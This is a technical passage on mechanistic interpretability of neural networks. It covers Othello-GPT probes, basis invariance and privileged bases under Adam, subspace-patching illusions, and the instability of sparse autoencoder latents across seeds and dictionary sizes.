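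This account also roughly predicts the 75 per cent. Black and white discs have the same average position in this plane, so a trained logistic probe does no better than chance on colour. It can still identify empty squares, which make up about 46 per cent of the board on average over a full game. A probe that identified all of these and guessed the colour at random on the other squares would score 73 per cent. The linear probes with the old labels therefore recovered almost no information about colour.

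Both sets of labels are valid. Two linear probes, one for odd-numbered moves and one for even-numbered moves, could read black and white well. But "mine" and "yours" are simpler labels, because the same rules determine which moves are legal for both players. Nanda and colleagues take this as a warning against projecting the analyst's preconceptions onto the network, and suggest that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer.

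Interventions give more direct evidence for the new labels. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations at every layer, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.10 errors with this intervention, 2.72 without it, and 0.12 with the more elaborate method of Li's team. The same directions worked whichever colour was to move.

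Networks don't always use a board state that can be read from their activations. Hazineh and colleagues could read the board linearly even in a one-layer network, but changing it there did not change the predicted moves as it should have. In their eight-layer network, interventions in the last two layers had no effect, although the probes were close to their most accurate there.

### Baselines for probe scores

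A probe can score well by using information that was already in the input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that probes succeed even on networks with random weights, and distinguishes finding that a variable is linearly readable from claiming that the network computes it. Nanda and colleagues probed a randomly initialized network as a control, and scored between 34 and 37 per cent. This control is weak, because a probe that always answered "empty" would have scored about 46 per cent.

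Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, set a more demanding baseline. Garg trained classifiers on simple summaries of the moves, which record who placed each disc but never work out which discs flip. The accuracy of these classifiers is the floor. Because the moves fully determine the board, the ceiling is 1. The normalized score is the share of the gap that the probe closes:

(probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

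When the board squares are labelled black, white or empty, the floor is 0.80 and the linear probe scores 0.74, a normalized score of −0.30. When they are labelled mine, theirs or empty, the floor is 0.81 and the linear probe's normalized score is 0.92. This is good evidence that the network keeps track of flips, which was the impressive part of the original claim.

The same activations score high under the other labels, so the negative score doesn't show that the network encodes less information than the summaries contain. The summaries state who placed each disc, so the classifiers used to set the floor don't have to solve the XOR problem. The type of probe also matters. Garg's non-linear probe for black and white closed only 45 per cent of the gap, an accuracy of about 89 per cent, whereas Nanda and colleagues report an accuracy of up to 98.7 per cent for theirs.

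### Scrambled names for the squares

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) changed the input encoding instead of the labels. They trained one network on a mixture of ordinary Othello and Iago, a version with the same rules but with the tokens for the squares scrambled. They then fitted separate linear probes for the two games and compared the probes' directions.

The directions for corresponding squares had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, no better than chance. Rotating one set to match the other as closely as possible raised the similarity to 0.98. Part of that rise is automatic, because with only 192 directions in a space of 512 dimensions, a rotation can bring even unrelated sets to 0.68. A more flexible map could raise their similarity further.

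In a second test, which does not depend on the probes, Chawla and colleagues fitted a single rotation to pairs of activations from the two games, pooled across all layers. They then gave the network an ordinary Othello game, rotated its activations at one layer, and checked whether it predicted the right moves in Iago. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uniform guessing, the network scored close to 1 at every layer but the last, compared with −2.9 without the rotation.

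The same network design also allows a comparison with rule changes. When two games shared tokens but differed in which discs a move flips, the raw similarity was about 0.95 in the early and late layers. It was still about 0.67 when the second game had a different starting position, different legal moves and deleted discs instead of flipping them. Renaming the squares therefore changed the board's directions more than changing the rules did. A probe direction found under one encoding may be useless under another, even if the directions are arranged almost identically relative to one another.

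This kind of equivalence would be less surprising between two networks trained separately, one on each game, because token embeddings start out random and renaming the tokens only reassigns random numbers. The experiment shows that a single network trained on both games at once also developed matching internal boards for them.

### Symbols, words and code

People can also present the same sum to a language model as an equation, a word problem or a line of Python. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether each of three Llama 3 models uses the same neurons for all three formats. They used activation patching to rank neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer in each format, then kept those that ranked highly in every format.

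The overlap between formats was greatest among the top 50 to 100 or so neurons per layer and declined as the researchers included lower-ranked ones. In the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters, they kept the shared neurons in the late layers and replaced the activations of all the others with averages. For addition and subtraction, keeping 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer was enough to preserve most of the signal for the correct answer. Removing the shared neurons did severe damage, while removing the same number of random neurons did little. These experiments left intact the attention heads and the earlier layers, where a model would have to extract the numbers and the operation from each format. Other researchers have found circuits that change with a prompt's wording.

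The models sometimes solved a problem in one format and failed it in another. When Naganna and colleagues copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one, they repaired more than 97 per cent of failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85 per cent in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons repaired almost none. They conclude that the models fail because of the state of a shared circuit, not because they use a different one.

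The repairs are weaker evidence for that than they look, because the copied activations come from the final position and from layers where a linear probe can already read the answer. Copying them may therefore just give the failed run a finished answer. The repairs show that the later layers can use the answer in the same form whatever the prompt's format, but not how the failed run computed its own answer.

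The neurons' functions were less stable across formats than their locations. The researchers labelled each shared neuron with the patterns it responds to, such as results within a certain range or with a certain remainder. On average, only 30.6 per cent of the neurons received exactly the same labels in all three formats, ranging from 20.1 per cent for multiplication to 53.9 per cent for addition. The sets of labels still overlapped considerably, with an average similarity of 0.75 between pairs of formats, where 1 means identical sets. Some of the mismatches may come from the labelling method, which assigns a pattern whenever a neuron's match with it exceeds 0.6. A neuron close to that cut-off can gain or lose a label with little change in its behaviour.

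## The choice of basis

To write an activation vector as a list of numbers, we need a *basis*, a set of directions for the numbers to refer to. The obvious choice is one direction per unit, but in some parts of a network other directions would work equally well. There, a claim about a single number in the list may reflect only our choice of basis.

### Changes that leave the function alone

Take two linear maps in a row, h = W₁x and y = W₂h. For any invertible matrix M,

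W₂W₁x = (W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁)x.

The network on the right has hidden activations Mh instead of h but gives the same output for every input. M can rotate, stretch or otherwise mix the activations, as long as we could undo the change.

A ReLU between the two maps rules out almost all of these changes. Suppose M acts on the preactivations z, and a matrix N has to account for the change after the ReLU:

ReLU(Mz) = N ReLU(z) for every z.

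If z is 1 on unit j and 0 elsewhere, column j of N must equal column j of M with any negative entries set to zero. If z is −1 on unit j instead, the right side is zero, so column j of M can't have any negative entries, and N = M. Now suppose a row of M had positive entries for two units, j and k. If z is 1 on unit j, −1 on unit k and 0 elsewhere, the right side in that row is the entry for j, but the left side is smaller. So each row has just one positive entry and, because M is invertible, each column does too. M can therefore only reorder the units and multiply each by a positive number. GELU, the smoothed version of ReLU used in GPT-2, allows only the reordering.

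A particular network may have more freedom, because the derivation requires equality for every z and real data cover only some values of z. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes several sources of this freedom, including a pair of ReLUs that are active on exactly the same inputs.

In a transformer, every layer reads from the residual stream through one matrix and writes back through another. We can rotate the stream without changing the network's output by multiplying every writing matrix by a rotation Q and building Q⁻¹ into every reading matrix. Other invertible matrices generally change the output because each layer first divides the stream by its length, which only rotations and reflections preserve for every vector. This normalization also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, but we can absorb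 the gains into the reading matrices before rotating. Some versions also subtract the average of the coordinates, so Q must leave the direction (1, 1, ..., 1) unchanged unless we first build the subtraction into the writing matrices. Q must be the same at every layer because each layer adds its output to the stream it received.

An attention head decides how much position i attends to position j by comparing a *query* W_Q xᵢ with a *key* W_K xⱼ:

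(W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) xⱼ.

An attention head's scores depend on its query and key matrices only through the product W_QᵀW_K. Replacing W_Q with AW_Q and W_K with (A⁻¹)ᵀW_K leaves this product unchanged for any invertible matrix A. In GPT-2 Small, one head's query and key matrices together have 98,304 weights, and this freedom makes 4,096 of them redundant. The value and output matrices, which determine what the head copies, can change in the same way. Many newer models rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on their position, which restricts A to matrices that commute with those rotations.

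### A rotation with and without a ReLU

Suppose a network has two hidden units that copy its two inputs, and its output is their sum. Rotating the hidden units by 45 degrees gives

h₁ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, h₂ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, y = √2 h₂.

The rotated network still outputs x₁ + x₂. But on the input (1, 1), deleting the first unit reduces the original network's output from 2 to 1 and leaves the rotated network's output unchanged. Whether the first unit matters on this input therefore depends on the basis, even though both networks compute the same function.

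Now put a ReLU on each hidden unit, before the output weights.

| Input | No ReLU, either version | ReLU, original units | ReLU, rotated units |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

New output weights can't make the rotated network match the original, because both of its hidden units are zero on (−1, 1) and on (0, 0), and the original network gives these two inputs different outputs. The ReLU makes the individual units a *privileged basis*, one whose directions are not interchangeable with others.

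### Coordinates and lengths

Claims about a single coordinate of the residual stream, or of a head's queries, may be artefacts of the basis. Claims about outputs and products such as W_QᵀW_K are safe. Claims about a subspace, such as how many dimensions it has and whether later layers can read it, are also safe if we transform the subspace along with the activations. Claims about angles are safe under rotations but not under stretching. We can choose A to give two different keys almost any cosine similarity without changing what the head does.

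Comparing lengths across layers is also risky. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, points out that we can multiply the residual stream by a different positive number at each layer without changing the function the network computes, because normalization removes the multiplier before any component uses the stream. This requires a multiplier on the connection that carries the stream past each layer, so the new network isn't quite a standard transformer.

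*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports a finding that the length of the residual stream grows exponentially with depth in several language models. This growth occurs in those models as written, but it does not show that later layers contribute more. A safer measure is the length of what a layer adds divided by the length of the stream it is added to. This ratio is the same in both networks. Mazaheri avoids the problem by taking every measurement after the model's final normalization.

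### Why some coordinates are special anyway

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether training could compensate for a rotation before a nonlinearity. They took an image classifier with 92 per cent accuracy, applied a random rotation to the first layer's preactivations, froze that layer and retrained the rest. They then did the same to each later layer in turn. Accuracy fell about as much as it did when the frozen layers had random, untrained weights.

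The residual stream has no such nonlinearity, so its coordinates should be interchangeable. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that in practice they are not. The gains in the normalization layers were an obvious possible cause, because they act on one coordinate at a time during training, even though we can absorb them into other weights afterwards. But Anthropic, which published the study, says the researchers confidently ruled out layer normalization and rounding errors. They tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, the usual optimizer for language models.

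Adam scales each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's own gradient. On the first step, this moves every weight by the same amount, so if the gradient is (2, 1), Adam steps along (1, 1). Rotating the parameters by 45 degrees turns the gradient into (0.71, 2.12). Adam again steps along (1, 1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original coordinates. Plain gradient descent steps along (2, 1) in the original coordinates with or without the rotation. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* explains that rotating the parameters, training and then undoing the rotation gives the same model with gradient descent but a different one with Adam.

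The most direct evidence comes from changing the optimizer's basis. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduces OrthoAdam, which computes Adam's running averages in a rotated basis. OrthoAdam almost eliminated the residual stream's *outliers*, coordinates with far larger values than the rest. Adam also seems to benefit from the standard coordinates. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters trained significantly worse when its parameters were rotated. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that rotating all the parameters together did more harm than rotating each layer separately, and that ResNets, a family of image classifiers, were less sensitive to rotation.

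Singh (2026) shows in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that the choice of basis can change what a network learns. Singh trained pairs of two-layer transformers on addition modulo 47. The two networks in a pair started out computing the same function and saw the same data in the same order, but one had the queries and keys of each head rotated. As a control, Singh trained other pairs that differed only by a perturbation of about one part in ten million.

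With Adam, the rotated pairs diverged at the first step by about four orders of magnitude more than the controls. By the end of training, their products W_QᵀW_K differed by 56 per cent. With gradient descent, or with a version of Adam that uses one shared scale for all the weights, the rotated pairs stayed as close as the controls. A choice of basis that makes no difference in a finished network can therefore act like a change of seed if we make it before training. We can't tell from the 56 per cent difference whether the two networks in a pair add in different ways, because networks with different products can use the same algorithm.

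### Do separately trained networks share a basis?

Each network can have a privileged basis without all networks sharing the same one. Brown and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers from different starting weights and matched their units one to one, as Li and colleagues had done in 2015. The correlation between matched units stayed well below 1 and barely changed as the networks became up to 32 times wider. At every width except the narrowest, the units of two untrained networks matched better than those of two trained ones.

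Earlier work had suggested that units do correspond across wide networks, because after matching the units of two such networks, researchers could average the weights with little loss of accuracy. Brown and colleagues found that greater width made averaging less harmful even without matching, and even when one network was untrained. They conclude that wide networks tolerate averaging partly because they are robust to noise. But low correlations between units do not rule out shared subspaces like those Li and colleagues found.

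In a further experiment, Brown and colleagues copied the early blocks of a trained network into a new one, froze them and trained the rest from scratch. Copying two blocks was enough to make the units in later layers match much better. This worked in both a convolutional network and a vision transformer. They suggest that the residual stream carries the early layers' basis forward.

#### Nine seeds of one language model

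McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine copies of the 70-million-parameter language model Pythia-70m, trained from different seeds. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream of one copy, applied it to the others and measured explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction, 0 for always predicting the mean and negative for anything worse. Averaged over the other copies, explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across seven places in the network and was negative from the third layer on.

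McCann then fitted a rotation that brought the second model's activations as close as possible to the first's, and applied the same autoencoder to the rotated activations. Explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. Because the autoencoder stayed the same, the initial failure was not caused by variation between autoencoders trained from different seeds.

The fitted rotations looked random. Their average distance from the identity was 31.99, and the expected distance for a random rotation in 512 dimensions is 32. This is because a rotation R of d dimensions lies √(2d − 2 × trace of R) from the identity, and a random rotation has a trace near zero. Reordering the coordinates could give the same distance, but the fitted rotations were hardly closer to any reordering than random rotations would be.

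This is good evidence that the coordinates of one seed have no meaning in another, but weaker evidence that the features are otherwise the same. In a smaller transformer that McCann trained on nested brackets, random noise with matching mean and covariance scored 0.94 to 0.98 on the autoencoder, almost as high as the rotated activations. A rotation that only lines up the directions of greatest variance could therefore restore most of the reconstruction. A stricter test compares when each latent is active in the two Pythia models. Before the rotation, the average correlation was at most 0.08. Afterwards it was between 0.25 and 0.44, and at most about half of the latents exceeded 0.5.

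McCann also reports that autoencoders trained separately on each seed have closely matching output directions, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9. This is hard to reconcile with a random rotation, which should leave even the best matches below 0.2. McCann explains the result by saying that only the autoencoder's input side receives activations in a rotated frame. However, the output side has to reconstruct activations in that same frame.

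The results also do not show that the models are the same up to a rotation of the residual stream. That would require one rotation for the whole network, and McCann fitted a separate one at each place. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) reports a case where one rotation would not be enough. After Oskin aligned two GPT-2-sized models from different seeds by the directions from which they read their outputs, the directions that represented concepts in the middle layers were still about 90 degrees apart, no closer than unrelated directions. Oskin also trained models to use a random basis chosen in advance in those layers, without loss of quality, so the task does not seem to require any particular basis.

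#### The steering results

McCann writes in the abstract that the fitted rotation also transfers *steering vectors*, directions that a researcher adds to the activations to change a model's behaviour. The reported experiments don't test this. McCann built vectors for sentiment, a preference between names and the size of numbers, then added them to models trained from other seeds without rotating them, and reports no results for rotated vectors.

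McCann describes the unrotated vectors as having an "inverted" effect in other seeds. The experiments measured this effect by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the size of a change in the model's predictions but not its direction. The vectors changed the other seeds' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as those of the seed they came from. A vector meant to make text more positive could have an effect that large without making text more negative. The rotation account doesn't predict a reversal either, because a random rotation in 512 dimensions turns a vector roughly perpendicular to where it started. The experiments do support the narrower conclusion that a steering vector from one seed is unsafe to use unchanged in another. The results would look much the same if the two models had no features in common.

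### The subspace-patching illusion

Researchers also use activation patching to look for a feature's direction within one network. They replace the activation's component along a candidate direction with its value from another input and leave the perpendicular components alone. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a patch can have the predicted effect even when the network doesn't normally use that direction. Their smallest example is a linear network that copies its input:

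h = (x, 0, x), y = 2h₂ + h₃.

The signal travels through h₃. Changing h₁ has no effect on the output, so h₁ is *disconnected*. h₂ is *dormant* because it would affect the output but is always zero. Suppose we patch the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The hidden vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had replaced the signal in h₃. The runs differ along the patched direction only because h₁ differs, and the patch converts part of that difference into a change in h₂.

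The same thing happens in GPT-2 Small. If a prompt mentions Mary and John going to a store and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model predicts "Mary". Earlier work had found that a group of attention heads passes on the position of the repeated name, and that the MLP (the block of GELU units) in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to search for a single direction that carries this information, first in that MLP and then in the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

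| Patch | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only its connected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only its disconnected part | 0% | 13.9% |

For the residual stream, "connected" means readable by the three attention heads that copy the name, which is an approximation. The direction there works for the expected reason, since its connected part alone produces nearly all of the effect. In the MLP, neither part has much effect without the other, as in the small example. Makelov and colleagues found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so a successful patch is poor evidence that the MLP had learned anything about names. They found similar directions for facts such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, which helps explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers that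 don't seem to store it.

In the small network, however, which direction counts as illusory depends on the basis. Makelov and colleagues rewrite its hidden layer in rotated coordinates:

u₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2

u₂ = (−h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃)/√6

u₃ = (−h₁ + h₂ + h₃)/√3

The output is now √2u₁ + √3u₃. The signal travels through u₁, the supposedly illusory direction, because u₂ is disconnected and u₃ is dormant (always zero). The old h₃ is now a mixture of a disconnected direction and a dormant one. Both patches still change the output as before. Because the hidden layer is linear, the network's function doesn't favour either account of the signal's normal route.

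For GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues reply that a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream. They argue that attention heads and MLPs do different kinds of work, so a description that mixes them would be less principled. They think it unlikely that the MLP contains two real signals that cancel out, which would explain why patching the whole MLP has little effect. One reason is that the argument for illusory directions applies to every MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and it would be surprising if all of those MLPs took part in the computation. They advise searching in the residual stream, where information can't bypass the patch, and checking how the network writes and reads any direction the search finds.

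### Descriptions that do not depend on the basis

For attention heads, the simplest solution is to describe the product W_QᵀW_K instead of W_Q and W_K separately. Rotating the residual stream still changes the product's entries, but not its singular values, which measure how strongly it acts along each of its main directions. Singh used the singular values to compare optimizers and found that Adam's changes to the product were spread over more directions than gradient descent's (an effective rank of 17.1 against 12.3).

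Products also help when researchers combine models. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by adding the product BA of two thin matrices, together called an adapter, to its frozen weights. Singh trained pairs of adapters on text from equivalent starting points and averaged their products. This barely reduced prediction accuracy, even though the products had drifted apart. But when Adam trained two equivalent copies of a whole network on text, averaging their weights noticeably increased the loss, even after the copies were aligned with the best rotation. Working with products removes differences in how a network is written, but not the differences that develop from them when Adam trains the network.

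Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tried to find a standard basis for every layer. Starting from the output and working backwards, their method:

1. finds the directions in which a layer's activations vary, drops those with almost no variance and rescales the rest to have equal variance;
2. measures how the next layer's features respond to small changes in each direction;
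3. rotates the basis to line up with the strongest responses, drops directions that have no effect and scales the others by their importance.

The first step undoes any stretching, so two equivalent versions of a layer can then differ only by a rotation or reflection. The third step sets the rotation. Both versions therefore end up with the same basis, apart from ties, signs and the cut-offs for dropping directions. That basis still depends on the data used to measure the variation and the responses.

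On a modular addition transformer and a small image classifier, this basis isolated the directions that mattered for the computation better than principal components did, and its features had fewer interactions between layers. On two language models, GPT-2 Small and a model trained on children's stories, the interactions were sometimes sparser than with principal components but still dense, and the features were no easier to interpret. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the method in its current form isn't applicable to large language models. The method relies on a layer having no more features than dimensions. If language models represent more features than that, no basis can give each feature its own direction, and researchers need a dictionary with more directions than the layer has dimensions.

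## Sparse autoencoders: random seed and dictionary size

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such a dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of non-negative numbers z, and its decoder uses these numbers to rebuild x:

z = σ(W x + b)

x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + ... + z_F d_F

Each of the F entries is a latent, with an activation zᵢ and a direction dᵢ of length 1. In the basic version, σ is ReLU and training minimizes

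|x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + ... + z_F).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, drives most activations to zero, so each x becomes a sum of a few directions. If the directions did not have a fixed length, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

The analyst chooses the seed for the SAE's starting weights, the dictionary size F, the sparsity and the activation rule σ. With ReLU, the penalty weight λ controls sparsity. TopK SAEs need no penalty because they keep only the k largest activations and set the rest to zero. JumpReLU SAEs set an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent. None of these choices affects the network under study, so a rotation between separately trained networks can't explain why two SAEs trained on it differ.

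### Different seeds, different latents

Latents, like the units of a layer, have to be paired up before two SAEs can be compared. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They ran it once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder weights. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

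Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained from different seeds on the same MLP layer of Pythia-160m with the same data in the same order, shared only 42 per cent of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Comparing each latent with its nearest neighbour gave almost the same result, so the strict pairing rule does not explain the low overlap. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs.

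Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use that description to predict when the latent was active. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to fragments of words, and the two had a cosine similarity of 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that any single training run probably misses some interpretable features.

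The shared fraction fell as the dictionary grew and as k increased, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. These results help explain why *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reported a much higher figure than the low ones above. It compared two GPT-2 SAEs, each trained with a sparsity penalty and only 3,072 latents, and found a close counterpart for 94 per cent of the latents.

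The effect of the activation rule is still disputed. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) note in *Ablating Archetypes* that another group found TopK SAEs more consistent than standard ones in the settings it selected. Paulo and Belrose suggest that dead latents, which never become active, may explain part of the discrepancy. Two SAEs with many dead latents can share the directions they use even if most of their directions differ.

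### Unstable latents and recurring subspaces

To study which latents reappear across seeds, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64, changing only the seed. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. About 52 per cent of latents were *stable*, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and about 10 per cent were *unstable*, reappearing in at most 5 per cent.

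The researchers then deleted latents of each kind from the reconstruction. Unstable latents were active less often (on 0.18 per cent of tokens, against 0.44 per cent for stable ones), so they deleted four unstable latents for every stable one. Deleting the stable latents still worsened the reconstruction much more, as well as GPT-2's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the original activations. Unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling. Among latents with good automatic descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3 per cent of those of stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1 per cent of descriptions for unstable latents and 32.0 per cent for stable ones.

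A latent can fail to reappear even though the new SAE represents the same information. Suppose some activations are spread evenly over all directions in a plane. One SAE learns directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another learns directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. Both can express any vector in the plane as a non-negative combination of two neighbouring directions. For example, the vector of length 1 at 30° is

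1.15 × (direction at 0°) + 0.58 × (direction at 120°)

in the first dictionary and

1.15 × (direction at 60°) + 0.58 × (direction at 300°)

in the second. The second dictionary is the first one turned by 60°, so on these data the two can achieve exactly the same reconstruction error and penalty. But no direction in one has a cosine above 0.5 with any direction in the other. By the 0.7 rule the SAEs share no latents, although both cover the whole plane.

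Language models do contain planes of this sort. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites work that found days, months and years arranged in circles.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features unrelated directions and put the other 20 in a single plane. The 80 unrelated features reappeared in nearly every SAE, with latents that closely matched the true directions, while the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

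The evidence from GPT-2 is less direct. The unstable latents were concentrated in fewer dimensions than the stable ones. Their effective rank was 59 to 65 per cent of the full space, compared with about 80 per cent for the stable latents. The main directions of the unstable latents in one SAE also captured much of the variance of the unstable latents in others. However, a random subspace with 60 per cent of the dimensions would capture 60 per cent of the variance on average, so some of this agreement is expected by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have identified one mechanism that can make latents unstable, but have not shown that it explains every case.

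### Splitting and absorption

Changing the dictionary size has more systematic effects. In *feature splitting*, several narrower latents in a large SAE replace one latent in a small SAE. Leask and colleagues cite the well-known example of a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger SAE, it split into three latents, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

In *feature absorption*, a general latent survives but fails to respond to some of the inputs it should cover. Shi and colleagues describe a latent in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, that responds to words beginning with S but not to "short", which has a separate latent. Setting the "short" latent to zero greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct first letter. This effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the part of the latent's direction that indicated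 an initial S. The "short" latent had therefore taken over from the general latent in representing the first letter of this word.

Absorption can lower the training loss. Let p and c be perpendicular directions of length 1, with c representing a feature that occurs only with p. The possible inputs are 0, p and p + c. A dictionary with the directions p and c reconstructs p + c using two latent activations of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If (p + c)/√2 replaces c, the new latent can reconstruct p + c by itself with an activation of √2, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly. In the second, the encoder can turn off the latent for p when c is present by computing max(0, p·x − c·x), which is 1 when x = p and 0 when x = p + c.

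Dictionaries that are too small do the opposite and merge several correlated features into one latent, which Shi and colleagues call *hedging*. The network may merge these features too, so a merged latent isn't necessarily a mistake.

### The search for canonical units

Leask and colleagues asked whether some dictionary size would yield *canonical* units, a unique and complete list of features that do not break down further. They trained eight SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, with dictionary sizes from 768 to 98,304 latents.

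To test whether smaller SAEs were complete, they copied latents into them from larger ones. This usually improved the reconstruction if the smaller SAE had no close counterpart to the copied latent. If it did have one, the reconstruction usually got worse, because the same information then entered the sum twice. Adding all the latents without a close counterpart from the 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent one reduced the squared error by almost 10 per cent. One of these latents responded to the phrase "make sure". Small SAEs therefore miss some information altogether, rather than just describing it more coarsely.

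The cosine similarity cut-off used to separate the two kinds of latent was 0.7 for GPT-2 but had to be 0.4 for Gemma 2, so the boundary is an analyst's choice.

To test whether latents break down further, Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE*, which is an SAE trained on the directions of another SAE. In their example, each image contains a red, green or blue shape that is a circle, square or triangle. A small SAE can use three latents for colour and three for shape, with two active at a time. A larger one can use nine latents, one for each combination, with only one active. This is sparser, but a latent such as "blue square" is not a basic unit because it combines a colour and a shape.

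The meta-SAE used about four of its 2,304 latents to represent each of the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, astronomy, Germany and words starting with a capital E. To test whether such parts are meaningful, a language model was given only the descriptions of a latent's parts and picked the latent from five candidates. It was right 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. The parts also resembled latents that an ordinary SAE of similar size had learned.

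Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives canonical units, and advise trying several and choosing the one that suits the task. The evidence that latents are composite is weaker than the evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete. The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein latent may also contain something specific to Einstein. Shi and colleagues add that the meta-SAE reconstructs the SAE's weights and doesn't intervene on the network. It therefore doesn't show that GPT-2 itself builds its representation of Einstein from these parts.

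### Why splitting has to happen

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet under the L1 penalty. These conditions imply that no latent in such a dictionary is active only when another one is.

Suppose a dictionary has a "dog" latent with direction d and a "labrador" latent with direction l, and every labrador input also activates "dog". Let z be the labrador activation and θ the angle between the two directions. Now change l to l + εd for some small ε, and reduce the dog activation by εz. The sum stays the same:

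(dog activation − εz)d + z(l + εd) = (dog activation)d + zl.

The new labrador direction is longer than 1 by about ε cos θ. Scaling it back to length 1 means raising the labrador activation by εz cos θ, so the total activation changes by

εz cos θ − εz = −εz(1 − cos θ).

This is negative unless the two directions coincide, so the original dictionary was not optimal. The step requires "dog" to be active whenever "labrador" is, since otherwise the dog activation would have to become negative. Repeating the step eventually stops "dog" from activating on labradors, which is absorption. Splitting also removes the hierarchy, but by replacing "dog" with a separate latent for each breed.

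With enough latents, splitting goes further. If an input activates two perpendicular latents at 3 and 4, the activations add up to 7, but a single latent pointing straight at the input needs an activation of only 5. Dorrell shows that in a wide enough dictionary, the best solution has a separate latent for every direction in which data lie, although inputs close to the centre of the data do not need one.

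Feature splitting is poor evidence about whether a network organizes its concepts in a hierarchy, because the L1 penalty would produce splitting either way. In an artificial example from Shi and colleagues with only two true features, a dictionary of 1,000 random latents achieved a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents.

The theory assumes that the encoder finds the best activations for every input, but a single ReLU layer may not. It also doesn't cover TopK, although merging two latents would still free one of the k active slots. Dorrell examined 3,700 latents of a GPT-2 SAE and found no pair that violated the conditions on the web text used to train it. Some pairs did violate them on French and German text and on computer code. One latent responded to islands and beaches in the web text but to nested indentation in code, where it was active only when a more general indentation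 latent was also active. A latent's description can therefore depend on the data as well as on the SAE's settings.

### Methods for consistent dictionaries

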